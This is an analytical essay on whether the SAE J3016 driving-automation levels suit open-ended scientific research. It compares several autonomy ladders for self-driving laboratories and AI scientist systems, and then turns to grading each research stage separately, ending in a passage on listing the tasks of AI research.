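# Whether driving-style autonomy levels fit open-ended scientific research

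## What the driving levels measure and what research consists of

The levels of driving automation are six categories, numbered 0 to 5, for how a person and a machine divide the work of driving a car. SAE International, an engineering association, defines them in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. It issued the first edition in January 2014. It took most of the scheme from a study of the legal consequences of automation, published by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, which had five levels, and added a sixth at the top. Carmakers and regulators now use the numbers as shorthand. Scientists and AI developers have copied the idea to make scales for how independently a machine does research.

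SAE International published a newer edition of *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* in September 2026. It keeps the six levels and still ties them to the roles a design gives to the person and the system. The main visible change is a set of plainer one-line descriptions, which SAE International warns are not the definitions. The full definitions given here are from the 2021 edition.

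### The six levels

SAE International grades the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals. The boundary of the task follows an older division of driving into operational, tactical and strategic effort. Operational effort covers split-second corrections to steering and braking, and tactical effort covers decisions within traffic, such as whether to overtake. The dynamic driving task includes both but excludes strategic effort, which covers whether to travel, when, where to and by which route.

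A driving feature's *operational design domain* is the conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain roads, weather, speeds or hours of the day. In one J3016 example, a truck carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day only and on prescribed roads.

The *fallback* is the response, by a person or the system, when the system fails or the car leaves its design domain. A person may take over the driving. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, for instance on the shoulder of the road. SAE International calls this a minimal risk condition. Fallback is a separate ability from driving, since a system may handle all the ordinary driving on a journey and still be unable to respond to its own failure.

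The levels then follow from three questions about who does what, with a note on the conditions.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who acts when the system fails? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
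| 3 | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Any that a typical driver could manage |

Assigning each of the three jobs to either the person or the system gives eight possible arrangements. J3016 uses only four because the jobs pass to the system in a fixed order, first steering and speed, then watching the road, then fallback. At Level 1 the system does only part of the first job, and Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in having no limit on conditions. Some of the other arrangements exist in cars. A blind-spot warning watches part of the road while a person steers, and automatic emergency braking acts for an instant when a collision is close. SAE International doesn't count either as driving automation because, it says, neither performs any of the task continuously or changes the driver's role. The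 levels form a single sequence partly because such features are excluded.

To see what the numbers mean for the person in the car, suppose a woman drives from her house to an office across the city, mostly by freeway, and meets heavy traffic and then the scene of a crash.

With a Level 2 feature on, the car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the person at the wheel is still the driver. She watches the road the whole time, and if a faulty brake pulls the car to the left, she has to notice and correct for it. If she reaches a crash scene, she steers around the wreck, and there is no handover because she never stopped supervising.

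A Level 3 traffic-jam feature does all the driving in dense freeway traffic, and the driver does not have to watch the road. If the feature encounters a situation it cannot handle, such as a crash scene, it issues a *request to intervene*, an alert that the driver should promptly take over, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she does so. She must stay awake, in her seat and able to drive. She must also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, whether or not an alert sounds.

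With a Level 4 freeway feature, she is a passenger even in the driver's seat, and she may sleep. If the system breaks down, it moves the car out of traffic and stops by itself. The feature works only on freeways, so it alerts her to resume driving as her exit approaches. If she stays asleep, it brings the car to a safe stop. She will be late for work, but her safety does not depend on her waking up. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a public guide from the US road safety agency, says that at Level 3 "you must be available to take over upon request" and at Level 4 "you ride".

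### What the numbers leave out

In every version of that commute, the woman decided to go to the office. Her decision doesn't affect the level, and the same is true at every level of the scale. Even the Level 5 vehicle in J3016 drives to a destination that its user enters. SAE International acknowledges that the software behind a ride-hailing or delivery fleet may plan routes and timing and even select destinations. But it treats these choices as serving purposes that a human dispatcher or a company has set, and excludes them from the graded task.

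Some human help during the journey also leaves the level unchanged. If a Level 4 car stops in front of an object that looks too large to drive over, a remote worker can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the system to proceed. A worker may also send the car a new path around unannounced roadworks. SAE International calls this remote assistance, and it may include giving the system revised goals. The car remains at Level 4 because the system still does all the driving. A car at a high level can therefore rely on a fair amount of human judgment, as long as people only advise the system and nobody has to drive.

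The 2021 text also limits what a level establishes by assigning it to a feature rather than a vehicle. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and the level at any moment is that of whichever feature is running. The phrase "a Level 4 car" makes sense only for a vehicle that its maker built for driverless operation alone.

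A level expresses what the manufacturer designed a feature to do and is not a measurement of what it does. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish the level, so the manufacturer assigns it. Actual behaviour does not automatically change it. A Level 3 user who falls asleep still has the role of standing ready to take over, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, treats the level and the design domain together as a promise from the developer to the public, which seems the right way to read them. This promise establishes who should be paying attention, but other evidence is needed to judge whether the feature performs as promised.

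A higher number does not mean a better system either. SAE International describes the levels as nominal, not ordinal, meaning that they name different arrangements without ranking them by merit, technical sophistication or order of market arrival. Each level does add something to the one before, and *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, a summary from the American standards body ANSI, describes automation as rising on a gradient. The two accounts are compatible because the levels rank how much of the driving a design hands to the machine, not how hard the design was to achieve. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

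The shuttle scores so well because its surroundings are so simple, and the level alone does not show this. SAE International treats the division of roles and the range of conditions as two independent axes, which it collapsed into one list of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of any feature between Levels 1 and 4 therefore needs both the level and the design domain. (Critics of the levels within driving have gone further.)

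The driving levels also have no fractions. A Level 3 feature that can pull over safely in most situations does not become Level 3.5, because someone must still be ready to act in the others. It stays at Level 3 even if only one kind of emergency needs a person.

### A research project from question to result

Research has no standard list of stages, but a workable one includes choosing a question, reading, forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, analysing the data, judging what the results are worth, writing them up, and choosing what to do next. The last stage leads back to an earlier one, often to a new question, which is why people speak of a research cycle.

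A chemistry project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology illustrates the list. *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (Canty, Koscher and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic platform that searches for small, dye-like molecules. It starts from a set of desired properties: which wavelengths of light a molecule absorbs, how it divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and how quickly light breaks it down. Software predicts molecules that should have these properties, plans how to make them, and assigns the reactions to plates with 96 small wells. Machines carry out the reactions, isolate the products and measure them. The measurements go back into the prediction software, which proposes the next molecules.

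A *self-driving laboratory* is a robotic laboratory in which software chooses, runs and analyses experiments in a *closed loop*, meaning that the results of one experiment determine the next without a person deciding. The loop covers much of the research cycle but not all of it, and a person might still step in at some points within the loop.

| Stage | In the dye project | Where a person might act |
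|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The team wants dye-like molecules with certain properties | Setting the properties and their target values |
| Reading | Not a step in the loop | Selecting the earlier work and data to build on |
| Forming hypotheses | Software predicts promising molecules | Adding or striking out candidates |
| Designing experiments | Software plans the syntheses and fills the plates | Approving a plan, or rejecting a hazardous one |
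| Running experiments | Machines make and isolate the products | Clearing a fault, or doing a task by hand |
| Analysing | Instruments measure the products and software processes the data | Checking a doubtful measurement |
| Judging | Software uses the measurements to update its predictions | Deciding whether a molecule is of any interest |
| Writing | Not a step in the loop | Writing the paper |
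| Choosing what to do next | Software proposes another round | Changing the target, or stopping |

Several of these human entry points appear in the account by Canty and colleagues. The loop takes the desired properties as an input rather than generating them. When an operation goes wrong, the software that runs the equipment reports either an error the platform can recover from or one that requires a person. The second kind of report fairly closely resembles the Level 3 request to intervene. The designers also provided for people to perform tasks on the platform, since a person is sometimes more efficient.

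The platform also has a counterpart to the operational design domain. The team intended it to be a generalist, but made concessions over air-sensitive reactions, chemistry driven by light or electricity, and temperatures outside the range from 5 to 200 °C. The platform is less like a car in how quickly it gives feedback. A driver who steers badly sees the car drift at once, but neither the chemists nor the software can tell whether a reaction has worked until the instruments have analysed the product, which may be several steps later. Canty and colleagues raise this as a scheduling problem, because the platform revises its plan in response to results, and late results can leave two operations needing the same machine at the same time.

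### Automation and autonomy

The usual vocabulary blurs the difference between a platform that revises its own plan and one that follows instructions without help. Canty and colleagues found that earlier authors had used "autonomy" for automation combined with machine learning, for research that an observer could not tell from a human scientist's, and sometimes for automation alone. They propose that "automation" mean making a process happen without human intervention, and that "autonomy" mean giving a system "agency over the manner of its actions" through feedback and adaptive decision-making, so that it decides which steps to take.

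Automated and autonomous processes differ in what people must specify beforehand. For an automated process, they specify every action exactly and try to foresee each reasonable eventuality, which lets another laboratory with the same capabilities repeat the procedure. For an autonomous process, they state a goal and let the system work out the actions from the circumstances. On the dye platform, for example, the software can add a purification step for each reaction in a batch that succeeds. People could not have included those particular steps in the original plan because they did not know which reactions would succeed.

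Canty and colleagues argue, with good reason, that autonomy and automation can vary separately, so autonomy is not just a high degree of automation. People can do some of the physical work on an autonomous platform, so autonomy does not require complete automation. Complete automation can even exclude autonomy, because a process with every detail specified leaves no decisions to make. A laboratory may therefore want more of one and less of the other. Autonomy makes a platform harder to manage and scale up, and it reduces the raw number of experiments. It also makes the work less transparent, since the finished procedure may differ substantially from the one the experimenter proposed. In exchange, the platform abandons fewer experiments and can work with unfamiliar chemistry. On this view, the appropriate degree of autonomy depends on what the platform is for.

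SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" in J3016, partly because autonomy in law means self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands. The chemists' definition is broader, and a Level 4 car that chooses when to change lanes would arguably satisfy it. But it too concerns only how a system acts. The dye platform decides how to look for a molecule with certain properties after people have decided that such a molecule is worth looking for.

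Three differences between driving and research make it doubtful that the driving levels can be applied to research. A car journey starts with a set destination, but the goal of a research project may be open and may change as results come in. Driving errors usually show within seconds, while it may take until long after a research project ends to tell whether it succeeded. The driving levels also give the person one defined role while a feature is running. In research, people may step in at many scattered points to supply a topic, a correction or an approval.

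## The case for one ladder for the whole of research

Despite these differences, researchers have proposed a dozen or more numbered scales for research since 2020, many modelled on the driving levels. Most are single ladders, which give a whole research system or project one level. Ross King, whose group built Adam, an early robot scientist that studied yeast, makes the most direct appeal for a shared ladder. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he calls for scientists to describe progress with "one autonomy framework, not several overlapping stage systems".

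### Why supporters want one number

The most common argument for a single ladder is that the current vocabulary is too vague. Le Houx (2026) makes this argument in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* for large shared facilities such as neutron sources, where visiting scientists get a few days on an instrument. People in the field use "AI-driven" and "autonomous" for anything from a simple feedback loop, like a thermostat's, to a program that generates its own plans. A funder who reads either word in a proposal cannot tell how risky the equipment is, and a facility director cannot settle who would be liable for damage. Le Houx argues that with an agreed scale, the director could commission a Level 3 instrument with stated operating limits instead of an undefined "autonomous" one. Similarly, *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* ranks biomedical laboratories by level because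 people often conflate automation with autonomy, as Canty and colleagues found in chemistry.

A ladder can also help a field decide what to build next. In *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, Beal and Rogers (2020) compare the investigator to a driver, the laboratory equipment to the car, and an engineered organism to the destination. As they interpret the driving levels, separate machines under a person's supervision can reach Level 2, but Level 3 and above require one integrated system that runs in a closed loop. A Level 2 laboratory with plenty of robots should therefore connect them before buying more. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) adopts these levels partly because they "incentivize the gradual development" of fully autonomous systems.

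Supporters also hope that clear definitions will limit exaggerated claims. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems (software, usually built on language models, that carries out several stages of research in sequence), offers its levels as a "conservative vocabulary". They are meant to counter the assumption that a program must be autonomous if it turns an idea into a finished manuscript, even when people still have to check whether the manuscript is right. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) defines levels for chemistry so that people don't assume every chat interface is an autonomous laboratory. A system that only proposes procedures is at Level 1. To claim a higher level, its makers have to show that it can act, use feedback, recover from failures and stay within limits.

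Regulators already know numbered levels from cars. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that the US transport department told manufacturers to grade their vehicles by SAE International's definitions, and that NHTSA would review the grades and tell manufacturers where it disagreed. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that China has published the final text of its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risks of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, cites the driving levels to show that such scales can "anchor regulation and industry practice".

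Driving levels do set a precedent, but it may not apply to research. A car's level determines who is driving, and traffic law already gives the driver many duties, whereas hardly any law gives duties to whoever forms a hypothesis. A research level could still be useful to a regulator, but only once someone had written rules that depend on it.

### Four ladders, level by level

Four of the ladders illustrate the range. *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* (Takahashi, 2024) proposes seven levels for experimental science, which date essentially from a 2021–22 report. *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024) grades materials laboratories. *AutoResearch AI* covers research done with AI in any field, and King covers science as a whole.

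| Level | Takahashi | Hung and colleagues | *AutoResearch AI* | King |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Computer runs a program that a person wrote | People do nearly everything | People do the research, with ordinary digital tools | AI serves as an ordinary tool |
| 1 | Machine searches for an answer inside the computer | Machines do some convenient steps and part of the data analysis | AI helps with reading, brainstorming and drafting | System does one bounded task |
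| 2 | Machine searches by running real experiments | Machines do some critical steps, analyse all the data and assist decisions | AI does substantial work, and people verify it | System joins several tasks, and people intervene repeatedly |
| 3 | Machine forms and tests hypotheses in a format people chose | Machines do most steps and drive decisions, with human input as needed | AI coordinates most of the work, and people handle exceptions | System runs a closed loop within a question people set |
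| 4 | Machine forms hypotheses in any format | Machines do almost everything under a human supervisor | AI completes routine research without people | System sets its own smaller questions within a broad domain people define |
| 5 | Machine plans research for a purpose people give | Machines do everything, with people out of the loop | No such level | System finds important problems and invents concepts and methods |
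| 6 | Machine chooses its own purpose | No such level | No such level | No such level |

Takahashi arranges the levels by what a person has to supply. The reasoning comes from driving. Cruise control is worth more than a pedal, and a car that needs only a destination is worth more still, so a machine gains value as people instruct it less often and less directly. At Level 1, a person supplies the possible answers and a way of scoring them, and the search happens entirely inside a computer, as in the game of Go. At Level 2, scoring an answer requires an experiment. A mobile robot at the University of Liverpool worked at this level when it ran about 700 experiments in a week and found a better photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a reaction.

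At Level 3 the machine proposes explanations, but people have fixed the form an explanation can take. The example is a system that King's group described in 2019, which improved a model of how yeast responds to changes in its nutrition. The system chose genes to disable, had a robot disable them, and compared the cells' growth with the model's predictions. It could revise the model but not switch to another kind of model. Level 4 removes that restriction. The example is the discovery of Neptune, which began when astronomers explained disturbances in the orbit of Uranus by adding an unseen planet.

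These rungs make better milestones than a count of automated steps, because Takahashi explains why each one is hard to reach. A laboratory at Level 2 needs comparatively little to reach Level 3, mainly a model to update and a way to consult it when planning experiments. Level 4 is much harder, because the machine must connect raw measurements to concepts, possibly including some that people don't have. From that point, its science could diverge from human science and become hard for anyone to follow. Takahashi acknowledges that the number and order of the middle levels are somewhat arbitrary, and chose them to serve as a roadmap.

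Unlike the driving levels, which take the range of conditions into account, this ladder leaves out the difficulty of the problem. Takahashi expects that machines may reach Level 4 early on trivial questions while remaining at Level 2 on complicated ones. The level is also independent of ability. In a deliberately odd example, an artificial cell that built its own simple set of symbols for its surroundings to survive would, in a broad sense, have reached Level 6.

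Hung and colleagues, most of whom work at the Toyota Research Institute, developed their ladder from a spring 2023 survey of materials researchers, which drew 102 responses, 65 of them from experimentalists. Of the 54 experimentalists who answered a question about what they would not want to automate, 26% were comfortable with automating their whole workflow. The others wanted people to keep certain tasks, such as generating ideas, interpreting data and designing experiments. Hung and colleagues concluded that researchers want many different degrees of autonomy between none and full, and wrote the levels as a shorthand for them.

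The survey only partly supports that conclusion. According to the supplement to *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, the respondents were probably more familiar with automation than most materials scientists, because the team recruited them through its collaborators and social media. None of the questions concerned levels, so the answers show a demand for partial automation but not quite a demand for a ladder.

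Hung and colleagues grade a laboratory on five kinds of activity: physical work, routine data analysis, interpretation, decisions about the next step, and the passing of information between steps. Each level sets a minimum for all five, so the weakest activity determines the laboratory's level. In one project they graded, which searched for better ways of charging batteries, software analysed the data, interpreted it and chose the next step, while machines did most of the physical work. These four activities met the standard for L3. But people had to load the battery cells, start and stop the charging, and decide when the experiment was over. The steps were not fully connected, so the project gets L2. A test stand for battery electrolytes gets L3 because its whole workflow runs automatically, although people have to refill it.

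Hung and colleagues acknowledge that they combine several things on one axis, but choosing the research question is not one of them. A laboratory could reach L5 while working on an objective its owner picked, much as a Level 5 car drives to an address its passenger entered.

The survey *AutoResearch AI* treats the boundary between L2 and L3 as the important one, and draws it according to who vouches for the work. The AI Scientist, a program from 2024, generates ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code to test them, analyses the results and drafts a paper. *AutoResearch AI* keeps it at L2 because people still have to judge whether its output is valid, new and reproducible. A longer chain of automated steps would not raise its level. L3 requires results that are scientifically credible without routine human checking, and in May 2026 the survey found pressure towards that level but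 no mature example. It treats L4 as an upper bound for analysis.

This is the strictest of the four ladders and does the most to curb inflated claims. It is also hard for outsiders to apply. They can't easily tell from a published paper whether a laboratory's staff check each result because they have to or only because they are careful.

King makes the most explicit call for a single framework, but the proposed scale measures only autonomy, meaning how much people intervene. King asks researchers to report six other things separately: how well a system performs, how many fields it covers, how large an operation it coordinates, how often it errs, how important its discoveries are and how much harm it could do. A Level 3 system may discover something important, while a Level 5 system may produce trivial or mistaken work.

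The separation is sensible, as a different ladder shows. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also numbers its levels from 0 to 5, but Level 3 requires roughly the ability of an undergraduate or master's student, Level 4 approaches that of a doctoral researcher or professor, and Level 5 exceeds human ability. This scale has no clear place for a mediocre machine that works independently, or for a brilliant one that its owners supervise closely.

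The four ladders also place the same change at different levels. People stop choosing the research question at Level 6 in Takahashi's ladder, Level 5 in King's and L4 in *AutoResearch AI*, while Hung and colleagues' ladder does not address who chooses it. This weakens the argument from familiarity. A policymaker who knows cars will expect Level 3 to mean a machine that works by itself while a person stands ready to take over. That is a reasonable guess for L3 in *AutoResearch AI*, where people handle exceptions, but it is wrong for Takahashi's Level 3, which concerns the format of a hypothesis.

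*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAE International wrote its driving levels as a common language for experts, and that the media and the public adopted them although the wording makes no allowance for non-experts. If a research ladder borrowed the numbers, people would apply their existing beliefs about those numbers to research.

### A ladder whose top level is unwanted

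Le Houx designed the six-level BASE scale for large shared facilities and recommends stopping short of the last level. At Level 0, a person operates the instrument. At Level 1, it follows a fixed script and carries on even if the sample has fallen apart. At Level 2, it adjusts itself using simple signals, as a camera does when it focuses. At Level 3, it interprets what it is measuring and pursues features the user has specified, such as the notches where a battery particle is likely to crack. At Level 4, the system manages a campaign across many samples, and a person can veto its larger changes of plan. At Level 5, it forms a hypothesis, tests it and revises its model without human intervention.

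Le Houx gives two main reasons for not wanting Level 5 at these facilities. First, failures are expensive. Software with control of the hardware could drive motors into each other, wreck the equipment around a sample or lose the beam, and the downtime would affect everyone waiting to use the machine. Second, the experiments are too varied. A group that owns its microscope can spend weeks training software on it, but visiting scientists get 48 to 96 hours, and the next group brings a different problem. Level 5 may suit a chemistry laboratory that owns its equipment, but Le Houx prefers Levels 3 and 4 for a national facility.

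Even Level 4 is meant at first only for well-understood kinds of measurement. Software that seeks out surprising data may mistake a detector glitch for new physics, so Le Houx would keep experiments on unknown kinds of failure at Level 3, with a person checking the findings.

The levels can serve as a shared vocabulary even if the top one is unwanted. SAE International does not rank its levels by merit, and King accepts that people may closely supervise a very capable system for safety or legal reasons. But an unwanted top level is a reason not to use the levels as milestones, because a funder who treats them as targets would pay for something the facility should not install.

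The BASE scale also mixes the division of roles with technical performance. At Level 3, the whole loop, from reading the detector to moving the instrument, should take no more than a tenth of the time in which the sample changes noticeably. In Le Houx's example, a crack grows by 1 micrometre per second and the experiment has to show details of 100 nanometres. The crack covers that distance in 100 milliseconds, which leaves 10 milliseconds for the loop, but sending one 100-megabyte image over a standard fast link takes about 80 milliseconds. The instrument would therefore drop to passive Level 1 monitoring, although the same equipment might qualify for Level 3 with a slower crack. Under J3016, the fast crack would be outside the operational design domain and the level would not change.

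Liability was one of the original reasons for the scale, but the level only partly addresses it. Software needs a formal safety case before a facility runs it at Level 4, but the level doesn't determine who is liable after an accident. Le Houx uses a simulation of the instrument to decide that. If the simulation had rated the outcome as very improbable, the facility is liable because it supplied a misleading model. If the simulation had adequately indicated the risk, the user is liable.

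### One system, several grades

The ladders do not amount to a shared vocabulary, because they can grade the same system differently. A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, though other scientists have disputed its reported discoveries. It takes candidate materials from computed predictions, draws recipes from the literature, has robots carry them out, and uses the measurements to choose what to try next. Le Houx puts it at Level 5, as a demonstration of research without human supervision. King assigns it no number but classes it as a self-driving laboratory, which works within a defined experimental domain. By King's definitions that is Level 3, two levels below a machine that identifies important problems for itself.

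Part of the trouble is that Level 5 of the BASE scale is both a synonym for the self-driving laboratory and the category for systems that form their own hypotheses. Elsewhere in the same paper, Le Houx describes Level 5 as a "theoretical horizon". Perhaps the phrase refers only to shared facilities, but a reader could conclude either that someone has reached the top of the scale or that no one has.

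The disagreement extends well beyond A-Lab. *Position* (2025), a proposal for "intelligent science laboratories", has only four levels and puts the closed loop at the third, Level 2. The table shows where each source places a closed loop whose goal people have set, whether the source states the placement or its definitions imply it.

| Ladder | Range | Closed loop with a goal that people set |
|---|---|---|
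| Takahashi | 0 to 6 | 2 |
| *Position* | 0 to 3 | 2 |
| *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* | 0 to 5 | 3 |
| King | 0 to 5 | 3 |
| *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| Le Houx | 0 to 5 | 5, in the case of A-Lab |

Some of this spread arises only because ladders have different lengths and starting points, which a conversion table could handle. But a table would not resolve the disagreement over the Liverpool robot. Takahashi puts it at Level 2 of 6, because people set its range of options and its measure of success. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* gives a mobile robotic chemist as its example of A4, the second-highest of five levels, where a machine handles entire workflows with minimal human input. Both descriptions fit, because the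 robot did almost all the laboratory work but made almost none of the scientific choices, and its grade depends on which of these a scale measures.

Shared definitions don't guarantee the same grade either. Researchers at the University of North Carolina use five levels with the same names and define A4 almost identically. Yet one of them, Ron Alterovitz, says in C&I's *Letting robots into the lab could speed up science. Here's how* (2025) that most laboratories are at A1 or A2, a few may be near A3, and nobody has achieved A4. The robot in question had already been working for years. The two groups evidently disagree about how much has to go wrong, and how well a robot must cope, before it counts as adapting to unusual conditions.

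*AutoResearch AI* rates The AI Scientist at L2 because people must check its papers. Takahashi rates it at Level 4 because it expresses its hypotheses freely in ordinary language, but says this rating holds only in a narrow part of machine learning. A company could truthfully advertise such a program as "Level 4" and leave out that qualification.

This weakens the argument about inflated claims, because a ladder restrains publicity only if developers can't choose among several, and at present they can. Alexander Tobias, co-author of *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025), told Pharmaceutical Technology that some developers may be approaching Level 5, which he and Wahab describe as a full-fledged artificial research scientist. King wrote in August 2026 that no system yet matched the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. It is hard to tell from the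 level numbers whether Tobias and King disagree about the machines or only about what the top level means. Supporters of a single ladder could fairly reply that this confusion is their best argument, since the field now has a dozen ladders.

### Whether the numbering will settle

They can also reply that driving went through a similar period. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had its own five levels, and NHTSA issued another set in 2013, which Mobility Engineering says some people took for a competing standard. The first edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), did not fully define the three lowest levels. The 2016 edition clarified those definitions, and the US transport department adopted the scheme that year in place of NHTSA's language.

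The 2021 edition, published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, added terms for remote assistance and remote driving. It "tells the world that we're harmonized on the fundamentals", according to an interview in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* describes the successive editions as a learning process, in which a list of technical terms gradually expanded to cover the roles of people and then the running of fleets. Seven years passed between the first edition and the joint one, and Beal and Rogers adapted the levels to biology only in 2020, so by that measure research is not especially late.

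There are some signs of convergence among self-driving laboratories. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cites several earlier works for a scheme of five levels that runs from assisted operation to full autonomy and parallels the driving levels. But new schemes keep appearing. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026), which came out a month earlier, uses a working scale of four levels for its own purposes. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks promotes another six in Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?*

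The driving levels took years to clarify, which is encouraging for a research ladder, but the comparison is less encouraging about substance, because the SAE International committee had already settled the outline of its scheme. The 2016 revision of J3016 was substantial, yet it kept the names, the numbers and the distinctions between the levels. A government department also gave the scheme official standing, and no body has a similar position in research.

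J3016 also had an agreed task to grade. It could leave out the choice of destination because driving is a recognisable task without it. A standards committee could probably do the same for self-driving laboratories by taking the goal as given and grading only the loop that pursues it. For research as a whole, the committee would first have to decide whether choosing the question is part of the task. King makes choosing the question the difference between the top level and the one below, while Hung and colleagues leave it out.

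## The case for grading each research stage separately

A committee could avoid that decision by using a *stage profile*, which gives a separate grade to each stage or task of a research project. Choosing the question would get its own grade, so nobody would have to decide whether it belongs to the same job as running the experiments. A profile would also remove some of the disagreements between ladders, such as the one over the Liverpool robot. The robot would get a high grade for laboratory work and a low one for scientific choices.

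### Four kinds of automation

Grading each function separately is an older idea than the driving levels. It comes from research on people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, whose machines did only part of the job. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided such work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so one system has four grades. The division carries over fairly easily to a robotic laboratory such as the dye platform at MIT.

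| Function | In aviation | On the dye platform |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar tracks the aircraft in a sector | Instruments measure the products |
| Analysing it | Software projects an aircraft's future path | Software uses the measurements to improve its predictions |
| Deciding | A cockpit warning recommends that the pilot pull up | Software picks the next molecules |
| Acting | One key press transfers an aircraft to the next controller | Machines make the molecules |

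Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used a ten-level scale for decisions that went back to Sheridan's work in the 1970s. At level 1, the person gets no help. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, it acts without asking. It reports to the person afterwards every time at level 7, only on request at level 8, at its own discretion at level 9, and never at level 10.

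The four grades of one system can be far apart. An example in the 2000 paper is THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. It automates much of the sensing, the analysis and even the choice of response, but a person has to carry the response out. A single middling grade would hide that human role, which is what most people would want to know about THAAD.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant the model to guide design and did not assume that more automation was better. They wanted designers to ask first how a given degree of automation would affect the person working with it. It might reduce the workload, but it might also make people trust the machine too much, lose their skills or lose track of a situation the machine keeps changing. Designers should then consider how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong action could do. Where the risks are high, this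 reasoning favours plenty of automation in gathering and analysing information and less in making decisions.

The same reasoning applies to laboratories, and separate grades handle Le Houx's unwanted top level better than a ladder does. Software that only analyses images can't cause the motor collisions that Le Houx fears, so a facility could automate analysis completely and still require a person to approve any large movement. A profile would record this as two different grades, whereas on a ladder the facility has to stop at Level 3 or 4 and explain why.

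The four functions describe a few minutes of an air traffic controller's work better than they describe a few years of a scientist's. Each stage of a research project involves all four. Reading, for example, includes finding papers, working out what they show, deciding which to believe and writing notes. Even for aviation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens regarded the sequence as a simplification of how people think. Later schemes for research instead divide the work by the stages of a particular field.

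Beal and Rogers's ladder for synthetic biology shows the need to grade each stage separately, since "Level 2" doesn't show which laboratory jobs are automated. For data science, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*, divided the work into ten stages and 43 smaller tasks, and defined five levels of automation. They surveyed 217 people working in data science and machine learning and found that the amount of automation people wanted depended on the stage and on their own role. They concluded that users' needs did not justify automating the whole process.

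That survey is about preferences, and it predates AI agents that can write and run their own code. It supports using separate grades to record what people want, but not the broader claim that the work itself is uneven. Three years later, Hung and colleagues heard much the same from materials researchers but responded with a ladder, which grades five activities and reports only the lowest grade. The five grades would show that a single activity kept the battery project at L2, which a reader can't learn from the overall level.

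### Dividing AI research into tasks

Some of the most detailed profiles concern research on AI itself. Many forecasters think that progress would speed up sharply once AI could do all of this research, so they want to know how much of it AI already does. In Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), AI researchers expected the parts of their job to be automated at different times. They judged engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected most of the early gains to be in coding.

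The research group Epoch AI listed the parts of AI research in June 2026. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) begins by observing that forecasters mostly extend trend lines, which tend to follow whatever is easy to measure, such as the computing power that goes into a model or the length of the tasks it can complete. These measures leave out much of a researcher's job. Coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear test of success, is different work from adapting a small language model to a new use.

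Economists who study automation already have a standard list of tasks in O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations. Its nearest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which describes nearly everything such a person does, so a grade for it would mean very little.

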